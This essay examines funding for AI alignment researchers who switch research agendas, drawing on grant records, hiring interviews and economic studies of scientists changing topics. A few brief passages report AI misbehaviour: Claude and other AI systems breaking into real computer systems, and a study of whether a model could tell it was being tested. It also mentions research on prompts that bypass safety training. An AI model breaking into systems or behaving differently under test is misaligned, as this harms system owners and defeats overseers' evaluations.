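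Two proposals are too few to show what share of recent recipients are newcomers, but they are consistent with how the funders advertise. There is no public example from 2025 or 2026 of an established alignment specialist receiving a transition grant to change research agendas, though this is weak evidence because most recipients are unnamed.

### Why so few specialists appear

Specialists may rarely apply for money to change research agendas, they may apply and be rejected, or they may get funded and change agendas without calling it a transition. A funder would need to respond differently in each case. For example, advertising would help if specialists don't realise they can apply, but it would only produce more rejections if evaluators dislike their plans.

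The Long-Term Future Fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021 and 90 a month in early 2023, according to Bergal and colleagues. They do not divide the applications by background, so the totals reveal little about who applied. In 2023 the fund named people with several years of experience in their field among those it wanted to support, and a manager clarified that this could mean ten years or more.

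Gleave's reasoning about doctoral students suggests why specialists might still not apply for grants. He was often reluctant to fund doctorates because most of the students he would want to support could easily find money elsewhere, so a disproportionate share of applicants had been turned down by other funders. Specialists with good jobs don't need a grant either, but their employers usually pay them to keep working on the old agenda. This is a reasonable guess, but no funder has published the figures that would confirm it.

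Rejections are almost as hard to study. Excluding applications it dismissed at first look, the fund accepted 54 percent in the second half of 2021 and 24 percent in the eleven months to March 2024. The fund became much more selective overall, but the figures don't show whether specialists who wanted to move did worse than others. The AI Security Institute has published more about the selection process for its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and announced 60 grants, but those numbers don't separate applicants who already had an alignment agenda from the rest either.

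The Long-Term Future Fund might not have turned away a respected specialist with a new idea. Hubinger thought that researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure", so they felt free to work on whatever excited them, even if others disagreed. He would have supported Wentworth even without finding the particular project exciting. Habryka reasoned similarly about Turner. But these statements are about successful applications, and there would be no public record of a specialist whose plan to retrain failed to impress the managers.

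Public records are better at revealing moves that were not labelled as transitions. The word "transition" appeared in neither Turner's grant nor Kwa's, and the change is visible only when each grant is compared with the researcher's earlier work. The same comparison can show that a researcher stayed on the same agenda. Wentworth's $50,000 for general research would have let him take up another agenda without asking, but by 2024 he was requesting money to continue the old one.

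Applicants had a practical reason to propose a project rather than a period of reconsideration. Peter Hartree, who had worked for several years at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wanted six months for independent study and a few projects. Habryka approved of the idea and thought that people at such organisations should reconsider their careers from time to time, but that their salaries made it hard to save for this. Bergal and colleagues explain in the December 2021 report that the fund nevertheless passed Hartree's $60,000 grant to a private donor, partly because a charity must show that its grants benefit the public, which is sometimes hard to prove for independent study. An alignment specialist who openly asked for six months to read and reconsider might have met the same obstacle. A proposal for a paper in the new area would have been easier to approve and would look like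 ordinary research funding in the records.

Some moves may also be private. In the report on 2023 and early 2024, Zhang and colleagues count 25 recipients who asked for anonymity and 13 who wanted nothing published about their grants. Someone planning to leave an employer, or to abandon an agenda that their friends still work on, has reason to make such a request.

So public data can reveal some redirection that nobody called a transition, but it cannot show whether the remaining specialists never applied or were turned down. Funders could answer this fairly easily by publishing how many applicants already had an alignment agenda, how many of those wanted to leave it, and how many they accepted.

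### Newcomers and the mix of agendas

Defenders of the grants can reply that the grants are meant to bring newcomers into the field, so it would be odd to call them a failure because people already in it did not apply. This reply leaves open whether the newcomers would have entered without the money.

Newcomers can redirect the field even if no specialist changes agendas. Suppose 100 people work in alignment and 10 of them work on agent foundations. If 50 newcomers arrive and 15 of them choose agent foundations, its share of researchers rises from 10 percent to about 17 percent (25 of 150). Without newcomers, seven specialists would have to switch from other agendas to reach that share.

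In general, if *B* of the field's *N* researchers work on an agenda and a fraction *p* of *n* newcomers join it, its new share is

(*B* + *pn*) / (*N* + *n*)

This exceeds the old share, *B*/*N*, only when *p* exceeds *B*/*N*. Newcomers therefore change the mix only if they choose differently from the people already there. If only five of the 50 had chosen agent foundations, the field would still have grown by half, but the agenda's share would have stayed at a tenth.

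Newcomers can be flexible. Before taking her present job, Souly worked on cooperation between AI agents during her master's degree, then on value learning (how an AI system might work out what people want), and then on whether users can use prompts to bypass language models' safety training. She had no senior post to give up when she changed areas.

However, Gleave warned that research directions are often "surprisingly sticky" because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work. He was discussing a machine-learning student whose research had little direct bearing on safety. He was reasonably confident that the student would move to safety-relevant work, but put the chance that this would not happen within three years at about 25 percent. If that is typical, newcomers may stay for years with the first agenda they join, which would strengthen a small agenda but make people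 in a crowded one hard to move later.

Funders know they can influence which agenda researchers choose. The Long-Term Future Fund made it harder to get grants for mechanistic interpretability because more money and jobs for that work were now available from other sources. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as mild to moderate and say it was partly meant to encourage work on other agendas. They don't report what effect it had.

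The fund's earlier grants had helped that agenda grow. It had paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years and had supported Hoagy Cunningham on the same project. They worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported in this area. He also reported that a senior researcher thought Anthropic's own work on the method was much more valuable than the independent researchers'. The grants added people to interpretability, but how much they influenced the wider field is disputed.

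### Wentworth's argument about short grants

Wentworth thinks the usual route into alignment fills the field with people working on tractable problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), he imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, who each get a place on a training programme or a short grant. Alice tries to solve eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing positions in front of a judge. He soon has some small results, feels encouraged, and gets more funding.

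Funders can see Bob's results but cannot readily measure whether they reduce the danger from advanced AI, so the people who continue are mostly those with results to show. This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. Wentworth calls the outcome "streetlighting", after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He adds that many newcomers avoid the hardest part of a problem as soon as they notice it, and afterwards justify working on an easier version.

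This is a serious objection to relying on newcomers, because a funder controls who enters more easily than who stays. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder supports 50 newcomers on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones. After the first grant, 20 percent of those on hard problems and 60 percent of those on tractable ones have enough results to justify a renewal. That leaves 10 people on hard problems and 30 on tractable ones, so hard problems get a quarter of the remaining researchers instead of the half the funder intended.

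Even so, the mix may improve. If only 10 of the field's 100 existing researchers work on hard problems, adding these 40 survivors, 10 of whom work on hard problems, raises the share from 10 percent to 14 percent (20 out of 140). But if the newcomers initially copy the existing field, with 10 on hard problems and 90 on tractable ones, the same renewal rates leave 2 and 54, and the share falls to under 8 percent. Selection of the kind Wentworth describes therefore gives funders more reason to deliberately support neglected agendas at the start, or to judge renewals in them more patiently.

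It is not known how strong the selection is. Alice and Bob are invented, and no funder has published renewal rates by research agenda. Wentworth also largely assumes that most current research is misdirected, though he accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, in which case the same process would be useful. One reviewer of the essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to problems people can make progress on, and said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his account of the incentives insightful but thought researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

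Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants fit Wentworth's argument poorly. The fund repeatedly supported theoretical research by Wentworth himself and by Kosoy, but both were specialists with strong references, and the argument is mainly about beginners. A better counterexample is the $45,000 the fund gave Aysajan Eziz in 2021 for nine months as Wentworth's apprentice. Habryka knew little about Eziz but wanted more people to work with Wentworth. An evaluator who trusts the mentor can support a newcomer on a hard problem without waiting for early results, though the newcomer's next grant may still depend on results.

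Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, because in his experience they can see ways to begin on the hard problems. He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism groups, and suggests that these recruits form a community largely separate from the existing field. He agrees with the defenders that newcomers could redirect alignment research, but thinks funders have been recruiting the wrong ones and putting them in the wrong surroundings.

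### What funders and employers say they want

Interviews at MATS suggest that funders were encouraging newcomers to pursue the field's existing research directions. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams, Jones and colleagues, draws on 31 conversations with researchers, leaders, funders and others. Those who funded independent researchers thought there were plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals on a relatively small number of promising existing directions, such as MATS mentors' agendas, and fewer on speculative new ones.

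In the formula, this preference brings *p* closer to the existing shares, at least for agendas that funders already like. It could still help a small agenda if funders included it on their list. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interviews were anonymous and yams and colleagues do not say how many of the 31 people were funders. The Long-Term Future Fund's stricter standard for interpretability shows that at least one funder was trying to spread people across agendas during roughly the same period.

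There were also few jobs for newcomers with original ideas. The MATS study distinguishes people who run experiments quickly within an established agenda from those who connect theory and experiment to develop new ones. At small research organisations, the founder had usually already chosen the agenda and wanted staff to pursue it. Learning to set an agenda took years of argument with experienced researchers, often with little to show along the way. A newcomer with a six-month grant would find it much easier to work on someone else's agenda.

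Newer interviews suggest that this may change. MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They still preferred people who could quickly carry out experiments on established agendas, but most technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS suggested that training such people may now do more for the field than training more people for existing programmes. But employers that expect to want them in 2027 may not pay for their slow development now.

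The same interviews lend some support to Wentworth's point about time. Organisations told MATS that three months is often too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. A short grant would leave the same doubt, and an evaluator who can't yet judge independence will probably look at finished results.

BlueDot's current terms partly favor someone like Bob, because the weekly updates cover what recipients produced. But the updates also cover what changed in recipients' thinking, and BlueDot expects plans to change and accepts useful learning when the original path fails. Alice could therefore report that she had found out why her approach would not work and propose a different approach to the same problem. Whether BlueDot would then support her for longer depends on how its staff apply the terms, and they have not published any examples.

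Even a patient funder is limited by the number of experienced people who can teach newcomers. The organisations MATS interviewed in 2025 said that a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others was a major obstacle to growth. Newcomers will therefore tend to join agendas that already have many mentors. An agenda with three mentors who can each take four people a year has room for twelve, however many stipends a funder offers. To grow faster, it needs more mentors, and training them from scratch takes years. A specialist who already knows how to supervise research would have to learn the new subject but might still be ready sooner. Even a field that plans to grow entirely through newcomers may therefore need a few specialists to move first.

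## The case that money is not what holds specialists in place

Some well-paid specialists could live on their savings while switching research agendas, so if living costs were the only obstacle, many could already have moved. Nobody has counted how many did. Specialists may stay because they would also need someone to teach them the new agenda, a job in it afterwards, and a funder who will still be there in two years, none of which a few months' pay provides.

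People who hold this view can accept that posts and mentors also cost money. They object to giving it to the researcher as a short personal grant. Funders might still help by spending the same sum differently.

### Posts, mentors and 2,000 fellows

John Teichman's late-2025 interviews for MATS Research give the fullest account of hiring. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls, so even an organisation with money to spare may be unable to hire people who need teaching. It looks instead for researchers who can choose their own questions, work mostly alone and contribute immediately. Because a bad hire would take up scarce supervision, employers rely most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a recommendation from someone whose judgement they know. Academic references count for little because every professor seems to describe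 their students as brilliant. Some larger organisations had enough supervisors to take on more people but could not grow because internal rules limited their headcount.

MATS Research presents this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. It trains junior researchers, so it has a reason to stress how much employers value its fellowships. It has less reason to exaggerate the shortage of supervisors, because that shortage makes its alumni harder to place.

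Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from about three years of posts and documents, collected in late April. Research fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, although many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. Senior researchers who could mentor the fellows were scarce, and research managers were especially scarce. This is only partly independent confirmation, because much of Żurek's discussion of mentors relies on Teichman's interviews. Żurek also warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

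A specialist who wants an hour a week from an expert in another agenda competes with fellowships for that expert's time. If each mentor took four fellows a year, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 500 to 625 mentors. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and host people in AI safety, give the same number of fellows and estimate that the field has a few thousand researchers. Many of those researchers are presumably too junior to supervise anyone.

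Research posts are also competitive. According to Kairos and Constellation, a research vacancy often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a programme manager or chief of staff may draw five or fewer. They had an interest in making this comparison, since they were advertising a residency for people in those other roles, but it is consistent with the number of fellows looking for research jobs. A specialist applying for a post in a new agenda would compete with people who had just spent months working on it and whose mentors could vouch for them.

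A researcher who can't find a job can try to create one. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier essay by someone who had recently founded one, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb the available talent and that more people should start new ones. Several funders now favour founders. But a founder has to decide what other people should work on, and a specialist new to an agenda is poorly placed to do that.

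### Does the shortage of senior people help?

A specialist might expect to benefit from this shortage. Employers want people who can set a direction and work without supervision, and a specialist has often done both for years. MATS Research describes research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and scope projects sensibly, as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Some of a specialist's research taste should carry over to a new agenda. In a small field, a specialist may also know people the new employer trusts.

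Specialists struggle to change fields because they are expected to contribute immediately. Colleagues can say that an interpretability researcher is careful and independent, but they can't say much about how good that person will be at agent foundations. The researcher is too senior for most fellowships and not yet useful enough for a senior post. The Bridge track of the MATS Residency could suit someone in this position, but it has few places.

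A shortage also gives the current employer a reason to keep its senior staff. It may offer more pay, or more freedom within the old agenda, to someone who supervises four junior researchers. If that person leaves and needs 18 months to learn a new agenda well enough to teach it, the field loses six person-years of supervised work (four people for a year and a half) unless someone else takes over the supervision. The move may still be worthwhile if the new agenda is much more promising, but a funder who looks only at the stipend will overlook the lost supervision.

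AI tools may shorten the period of relearning, since a specialist could leave routine programming to them and concentrate on the new agenda's ideas. Teams at some of the leading AI companies told MATS Research that these tools had completely changed how they work within three years, and that experienced engineers were getting much more out of them than juniors. The experienced engineers noticed when generated code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it and built something that others had to rewrite. In an unfamiliar subject, though, the specialist would be closer to the juniors, since telling a useful result from a merely plausible one takes knowledge of the subject.

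The shortage of senior people probably makes it easier to move to a similar field and harder to move to a distant one. An interpretability researcher who takes up AI control can use much of the same knowledge of language models, and an employer might hire them at close to their old level. Agent foundations has few employers and few teachers, and less of what the researcher knows would be useful there.

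A specialist could also move into a new agenda by managing its research projects, earning a salary while learning the subject among people who know it. Żurek points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and organisations struggle to fill these posts. Some specialists would dislike giving up their own research, and management experience alone would not equip them to lead research in the new agenda. For those who want to manage, a job offer would be more useful than a grant.

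### Experienced people who tried to get in

There is little evidence about what happens when alignment specialists look for posts in another research agenda. The nearest comparison is with experienced people from outside the field. One set of 25 interviews included 18 with people trying to enter AI safety and seven with organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. In these interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

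Income was a concern for some candidates, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. But many of their difficulties were with hiring. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Nine candidates did not know which signs of ability employers were looking for, and three organisations admitted that credentials from outside the field were hard for them to interpret.

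A six-month grant would have run out two months before that eight-month process ended. A longer grant would have paid the rent without speeding up the decision.

The interviews probably make the field look harder to enter than it is. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in recruitment, which probably attracted people with bad experiences. Many also wanted jobs outside research. An alignment specialist would avoid several of their problems, having already learned the vocabulary and got to know the organisations and probably some of the people who interview candidates there.

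Slow, cautious hiring would still affect a specialist, and the field's small size can be a disadvantage. One interviewee held back criticism of an organisation because it also acted as a referee and was in close contact with other possible employers. A specialist who asks about work in another agenda has a similar reason to be discreet, since their current employer may soon hear about it.

### What happens after the first year

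Oliver Habryka and Mathieu Putz of Open Philanthropy disagreed about how much security a transition grant provides. Putz worked on the team that ran the career development and transition programme, and had mentioned the programme in a discussion about whether grantmakers should give money more freely to young researchers. The exchange took place on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, after Good Ventures had begun to withdraw from some of the areas it supported and before Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

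Habryka mostly advised against making a large career change based on this funding. Habryka argued that nobody should resign for a promise of one year's funding, because such changes usually take longer than a year and funding for the second year might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities or reputational concerns. Habryka recommended negotiating for two or three years of funding, or finding another funder to guarantee an extra year or two, and largely discounting informal assurances of later support from this funder and most others.

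Putz replied that the grants were one-off by default and that most recipients seemed to understand this, since most did not reapply. Most grants lasted less than a year, and the main exception was grants for doctorates. When the team paid for independent research, it sometimes told the recipient that it was unlikely to renew the grant. Putz guessed that most of the people the team supported found paid jobs in under a year.

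If that guess is right, a short grant is enough for most people, because a job replaces it. But the guess covered every kind of paid post and every kind of recipient, many of whom were newcomers if Coefficient Giving's examples are typical. A graduate who retrains for nine months and then gets a junior research job has done what the grant was for, but a specialist who spends nine months on agent foundations and then returns to a paid post in interpretability has not changed agenda.

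Habryka's warning about Open Philanthropy's preferences is harder to assess. The funder had stopped supporting Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone, which gave Habryka both direct experience of the risk and a grievance. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy avoided work that might make it or its main donor look odd, and doubted that several well-known theorists, including Garrabrant and Demski, could get its funding. When another commenter asked for specific evidence beyond the funder's dealings with Lightcone and with right-leaning figures, Habryka cited its withdrawal from work on the moral status of AI systems and on wild animals, but acknowledged that the explanation for the pattern was partly speculation.

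Good Ventures described the change as much smaller. It was leaving a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and expected to keep increasing its spending on most of the others. Both accounts could be accurate, because a cut of that size hardly affects a foundation's total but can end all funding for a researcher who has just moved into one of those areas. Before resigning, a specialist would do well to check how many independent funders support the new agenda.

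Some of this has since changed, though the default seems to be the same, as Coefficient Giving's page for the programme still lists "one-off" activities. Ozzie Gooen wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had heard the funder dissolved or restructured its team for setting priorities among catastrophic risks in mid-2025, apparently without a public announcement. Outsiders would find it hard to predict how such a change might affect a renewal. The Long-Term Future Fund, once an obvious second funder for independent researchers, has closed. BlueDot's transition grants and Lightcone Commons have opened, however, and the MATS Residency can last two years.

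The general funding outlook has also improved. Habryka had worried that few organisations could afford to pay for good work, but thought this might well change within a year or two. By 2026 Kairos and Constellation were describing people, not funding or ideas, as the bottleneck, and reported that many expected funding to grow significantly over the next two to three years. This makes it more likely that somebody will be paying for alignment research in two years. But a specialist planning to resign needs to know whether anyone will be paying for their own research in the new agenda, which is much harder to find out.

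### When the employer changes direction

Interpretability teams at two of the largest AI companies have recently changed direction while their members kept their jobs. The earlier change was at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the team there spent about a year moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out how a network performs its computations. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and that suit its particular strengths, and it measures progress on tasks with testable results. It had previously published negative results from trying sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools of the older approach, on practical tasks.

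Neel Nanda gave a talk about the change the day after the team published its reasons. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that one of the studies that influenced him was Anthropic's work on whether one of its Claude models could tell it was being tested. A specialist working alone on a grant could have read the same study and reached the same conclusion, but Nanda had a team that could act on it.

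Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, about a year after it began. The interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while also looking for new ways to describe how models think.

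Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output may miss problems visible in their internal activity. Claude and other AI systems have also behaved in unwanted ways, including breaking into real computer systems, and Anthropic needs people who can find out why. Interpretability researchers are well suited to this because the answer often depends on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

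None of these researchers needed a grant to change direction, because their employers kept paying them while they learned what they needed, and they kept their computers and their access to the models. They also risked less of their standing than someone moving alone would, because their closest colleagues were changing direction too and the managers who would judge their next results supported the change. In terms of the decision rule, their employers took on much of the switching cost.

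Both teams still work on interpretability, so strictly speaking neither changed its agenda. Even so, researchers who have spent years trying to explain how a whole network works would have to change their habits to find out why a model attacked a computer system, though they could still use much of what they know about the inside of a language model. The two cases are good evidence that an employer can turn an established team towards new questions within about a year, but weak evidence about larger moves. Neither team has published how many of its members changed their own work, or how many people left or joined during the shift.

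The employer also decides what the team works on. A company with models in public use understandably wants results within 18 months, and Lindsey makes a reasonable case that the work is urgent. But those priorities don't help an interpretability researcher who wants to spend two years learning agent foundations. A researcher who still believes in full reverse-engineering might even need bridge funding to continue that work elsewhere, rather than to change fields.

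Eight people signed the DeepMind post, so at least some of the researchers who changed direction helped make the argument for it. But a team forms its view collectively, within limits set by the company, and a member who disagrees cannot take the budget elsewhere. An employer may also close a team instead of redirecting its members, as MIRI did with its agent foundations team.

Large companies can also help individuals move between teams. MATS Research found that leading AI companies use their own engineers, who already know the systems, to fill many of the jobs that put safety research into production. A specialist at such a company may be able to change jobs without a gap in pay if the new team has room. Someone outside has to compete with those engineers, and the company's codebase is hard to learn from outside.

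### What longer or larger grants could buy

Defenders of transition grants have a good reply to the worry about security, which is to make the grants more secure. In the same LessWrong discussion, another participant proposed supporting people for an initial period of at least two years and requiring fewer results. Experienced alignment researchers would lightly mentor each recipient for at least a year to learn how they think, and these researchers' judgement would count for more than a grantmaker's. The proposal was meant for newcomers with unconventional ideas, but its terms would also suit a specialist who needs a long time to relearn.

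A funder can give recipients more security at a modest extra cost. Suppose a stipend is $100,000 a year and a one-year grant has an even chance of renewal for a second year. The funder then spends $150,000 per person on average, and half of the recipients lose their funding after twelve months. Guaranteeing both years costs $200,000 per person. The funder could instead decide on renewal after one year but promise in advance six more months' pay to anyone whose grant isn't renewed. This costs $175,000 on average ($100,000 for the first year, half of $100,000 for renewals and half of $50,000 for the final payments). Everyone gets at least 18 months' pay, and the funder can still stop supporting work that is going badly. The promise would have to be in writing, given Habryka's advice about informal assurances.

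Experiments are needed to show whether scientists change topic when given more time. In alignment, longer grants would at least fit the pace of hiring better. They would also give specialists time to produce work that people in the new agenda could judge for themselves, so money can indirectly improve their standing.

Money is less effective at producing mentors. A funder could pay an expert in the new agenda to spend a day a week with the specialist, which would work if the expert has free time but needs to be paid for it. If the expert is already supervising as many people as they can, the payment only moves a day of supervision from junior researchers to the specialist. This may be worthwhile, since the specialist might be able to teach others sooner than the junior researchers could, but the total amount of supervision does not rise until the specialist starts teaching.

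A funder could also pay an organisation to create a post. This would be better for a specialist than a personal grant of the same size, because it would provide colleagues and, if the organisation wanted to keep them, a job afterwards. But the organisation would still have to want the person, and someone would have to negotiate the arrangement. Żurek estimates that only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide and that they already have too much to do. Two-year grants would save them some work on renewals, but arranging individual posts and mentors would add more work than that.

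Some employers have suggested a cheaper way to deal with the problem of trust. They told MATS Research that they would like four-week work trials, purely to find out who would work well in their organisation. This would let them assess four or five times as many people. A specialist could take a month's leave, work with the new team and come back with the sort of evidence employers value most. For someone earning $250,000, a month's pay is just under $21,000, slightly more than the limit for one of BlueDot's Rapid Grants. The trials would favour people who can already do useful work in the new agenda, so they would help with short moves more than long ones.

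The obstacles are greatest in the smallest agendas. A three-year stipend would have given a specialist plenty of time to read Demski's papers on tiling, but Demski would have had no more time to explain them.

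## How established scientists respond to money for new topics

Nobody has measured what it would take to move an alignment specialist to another agenda. Economists have tried to measure it for medical researchers and university professors, who leave a long record of applications, grants and papers. They already have a reputation in one subject, so they resemble alignment specialists more than newcomers do. Their behaviour is the best available guide to the switching cost *C* in the decision rule, which so far has had only invented values.

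### Targeted calls at the National Institutes of Health

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) provides the most direct estimate, based on applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. NIH runs open competitions in which scientists propose whatever they like within its broad mission. It also issues targeted calls, known as requests for applications, each of which sets aside money for a single competition on a subject NIH has chosen. One call sought new technologies for studying the microbes that live in the human body. Scientists who don't want to work on that can ignore the call and seek an open grant for their usual research, so whether they respond to the call reveals something about their willingness to change topics.

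To find out how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. The comparison uses an algorithm that the US National Library of Medicine runs to find related articles. It gives each topic *j* in a document *x* a weight

*w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *λ* is larger the more often the topic comes up in the document, and *f* is how common the topic is in the literature as a whole. The algorithm calculates the similarity of two documents by multiplying their weights for each topic and adding up the results. The score barely rises if two papers both mention cells, but it rises a lot if both repeatedly mention the same rare virus.

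A funding call describes a whole area and an application describes one project, so the similarity between a call and a scientist's past work does not exactly measure how much they would have to change topic. Myers compared this similarity with the actual change in topic for scientists who did apply, and used the pattern to estimate how much all the others would have had to change.

The last step is a model of the choice to apply, in which scientists weigh the expected benefit against the effort required. Both depend on how similar the call is to their earlier work. The benefit also depends on how much money is available and how many rivals are likely to apply, since a large sum is worth less to each applicant if it attracts the whole field. Comparing how strongly scientists respond to similarity and to money shows how much extra money would offset a given drop in similarity.

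More money attracted more applicants, but scientists' similarity to the call mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile hardly responded, even though they were closer to the call than four-fifths of the others.

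### What a fourfold increase buys

According to the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, if one project is a standard deviation further from a scientist's earlier work than another, NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding for it to make the scientist indifferent between the two.

One standard deviation is a small change in topic. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. The average next project, one standard deviation further away, would be a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, again in rhesus monkeys. An outsider would probably say the team had not changed subject at all, yet it would take a fourfold increase in funding to make up for the difference.

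"Expected" funding is the size of an award multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, a one-in-five chance of winning $250,000 a year in an open competition is worth $50,000 a year on average. NIH could quadruple that to $200,000 by raising the award to $1 million at the same odds, or by raising the odds to four in five for the same award. So a funder that wants specialists to consider a new agenda may gain as much by making acceptance more likely as by making the grants larger.

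The often-quoted figure of an extra $1 million a year to change a scientist's direction by one standard deviation comes from a 2018 working paper. Its abstract appears in *The elasticity of science*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The published article's abstract says only that a small change of direction requires a substantial amount of funding, so the ratio, a fourfold increase, is safer to use. A fourfold increase adds three times the original sum, so the working paper's $1 million implies initial funding of roughly $333,000 a year.

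If the same fourfold ratio held in alignment, a funder that pays $60,000 for continuing an agenda would have to offer $240,000 for a modest change of direction, which is more than BlueDot's largest transition grant. But the ratio could be well below four for a personal stipend, because a dollar for living expenses is probably worth more to the recipient than a dollar of laboratory budget. NIH grants pay for a laboratory, where one piece of equipment can cost over $100,000, and scientists cannot take most of the money home.

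The estimate also describes scientists in general, most of whom presumably like their subject. Someone who has lost faith in an agenda has a higher *V*, the expected gain from moving, and needs less persuading. The ratio is therefore a better guide to the cost of redirecting contented specialists than to the cost of redirecting the few who already want to leave. Supporters of transition grants care mainly about those few.

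NIH's choice of subjects may also have affected the result. Staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and the director of the National Institute of Mental Health said one purpose of the calls was to open up neglected fields. If scientists had neglected a field because it was dull or unusually hard, some of them would have been reluctant to enter it however close it was to their own research. Requests from Congress also influence the calls and tend to follow the burden of disease and the scientific opportunities, which would make the subjects more attractive than average. It isn't obvious which effect was stronger.

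### Who answers a call, and whether they stay

Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and concluded that targeted calls may still more than make up for their extra cost, because more productive scientists seemed to pursue them. The earlier working paper had found costs and benefits about equal.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, report Myers's finding that targeted grants led to more publications because of the kind of science and scientist they attracted, and that the structure of the grants made no apparent difference. A call for work in a neglected alignment agenda might likewise attract capable people who already work close to it, which would strengthen the agenda without moving anyone far from their current work. In Myers's study, they add, recipients' papers were very similar to the call at first, but the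 similarity declined again a few years after they got the money. At least some recipients seem to have treated the new subject as a single project and then moved on to other subjects.

Mancuso and Broström's working paper compares applicants who won funding with those who lost, which Myers did not do. For 21 targeted calls that the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research ran between 2011 and 2018, they measured how similar each scientist's publications from before and after the call were to its text. They also matched the applicants with comparable scientists who could have applied but did not.

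Applicants moved towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did. But winners did not move detectably faster than applicants the foundation had rejected, and differences in how much people published afterwards did not explain this. The lack of a shift was most striking among men and junior grantees.

Writing the application may itself cause much of the shift toward a new subject. People read about the subject, meet possible collaborators and come up with ideas, and some pursue a cheaper version of the plan after a rejection. The applicants may also have been moving toward the subject before the call came out. In either case, the money itself changed researchers' direction less than the foundation might have hoped. The first explanation is more encouraging for a funder of transition grants, because it suggests that a call naming specific agendas could get some specialists to think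 seriously about them at almost no cost. Applicants to the main schemes in alignment are not asked to consider specific agendas in this way.

### The pivot penalty

Persuading scientists to move is of little use if their work gets much worse afterwards. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, tested this on most of modern science. They gave each new paper a pivot size, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far it departs from its author's earlier work. They counted how often the paper cites each journal and did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. Pivot size is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, which depends only on the proportions in which they cite the same journals:

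pivot size = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For example, suppose a researcher's recent papers cite journal X 30 times and journal Y 40 times, and the new paper cites Y three times and an unfamiliar journal, Z, four times. The lists are *a* = (30, 40, 0) and *b* = (0, 3, 4). Their dot product, *a* · *b*, is 120 and their lengths are 50 and 5, so the similarity is 120/250, or 0.48, and the pivot size is 0.52. A paper that cited only unfamiliar journals would have a pivot size of 1.

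Three cases from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had worked on coronaviruses in camels and then isolated the virus that causes COVID-19 scored 0.18. One who moved from studying HIV and influenza to working on a COVID-19 vaccine scored 0.51. Another, who had mostly studied the mathematics of where crimes occur, scored 0.95 for a paper on forecasting the pandemic.

Hill and colleagues then measured how often papers became highly cited, meaning in the top 5 percent for their field and year. Among 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were highly cited, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. They call this decline the pivot penalty. It appears in more than nine in ten of the fields they examined and has grown steeper over time in most of them.

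Papers with larger pivots were also less likely to be published. Among about a million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots were published within five years, compared with two-thirds of those with the largest.

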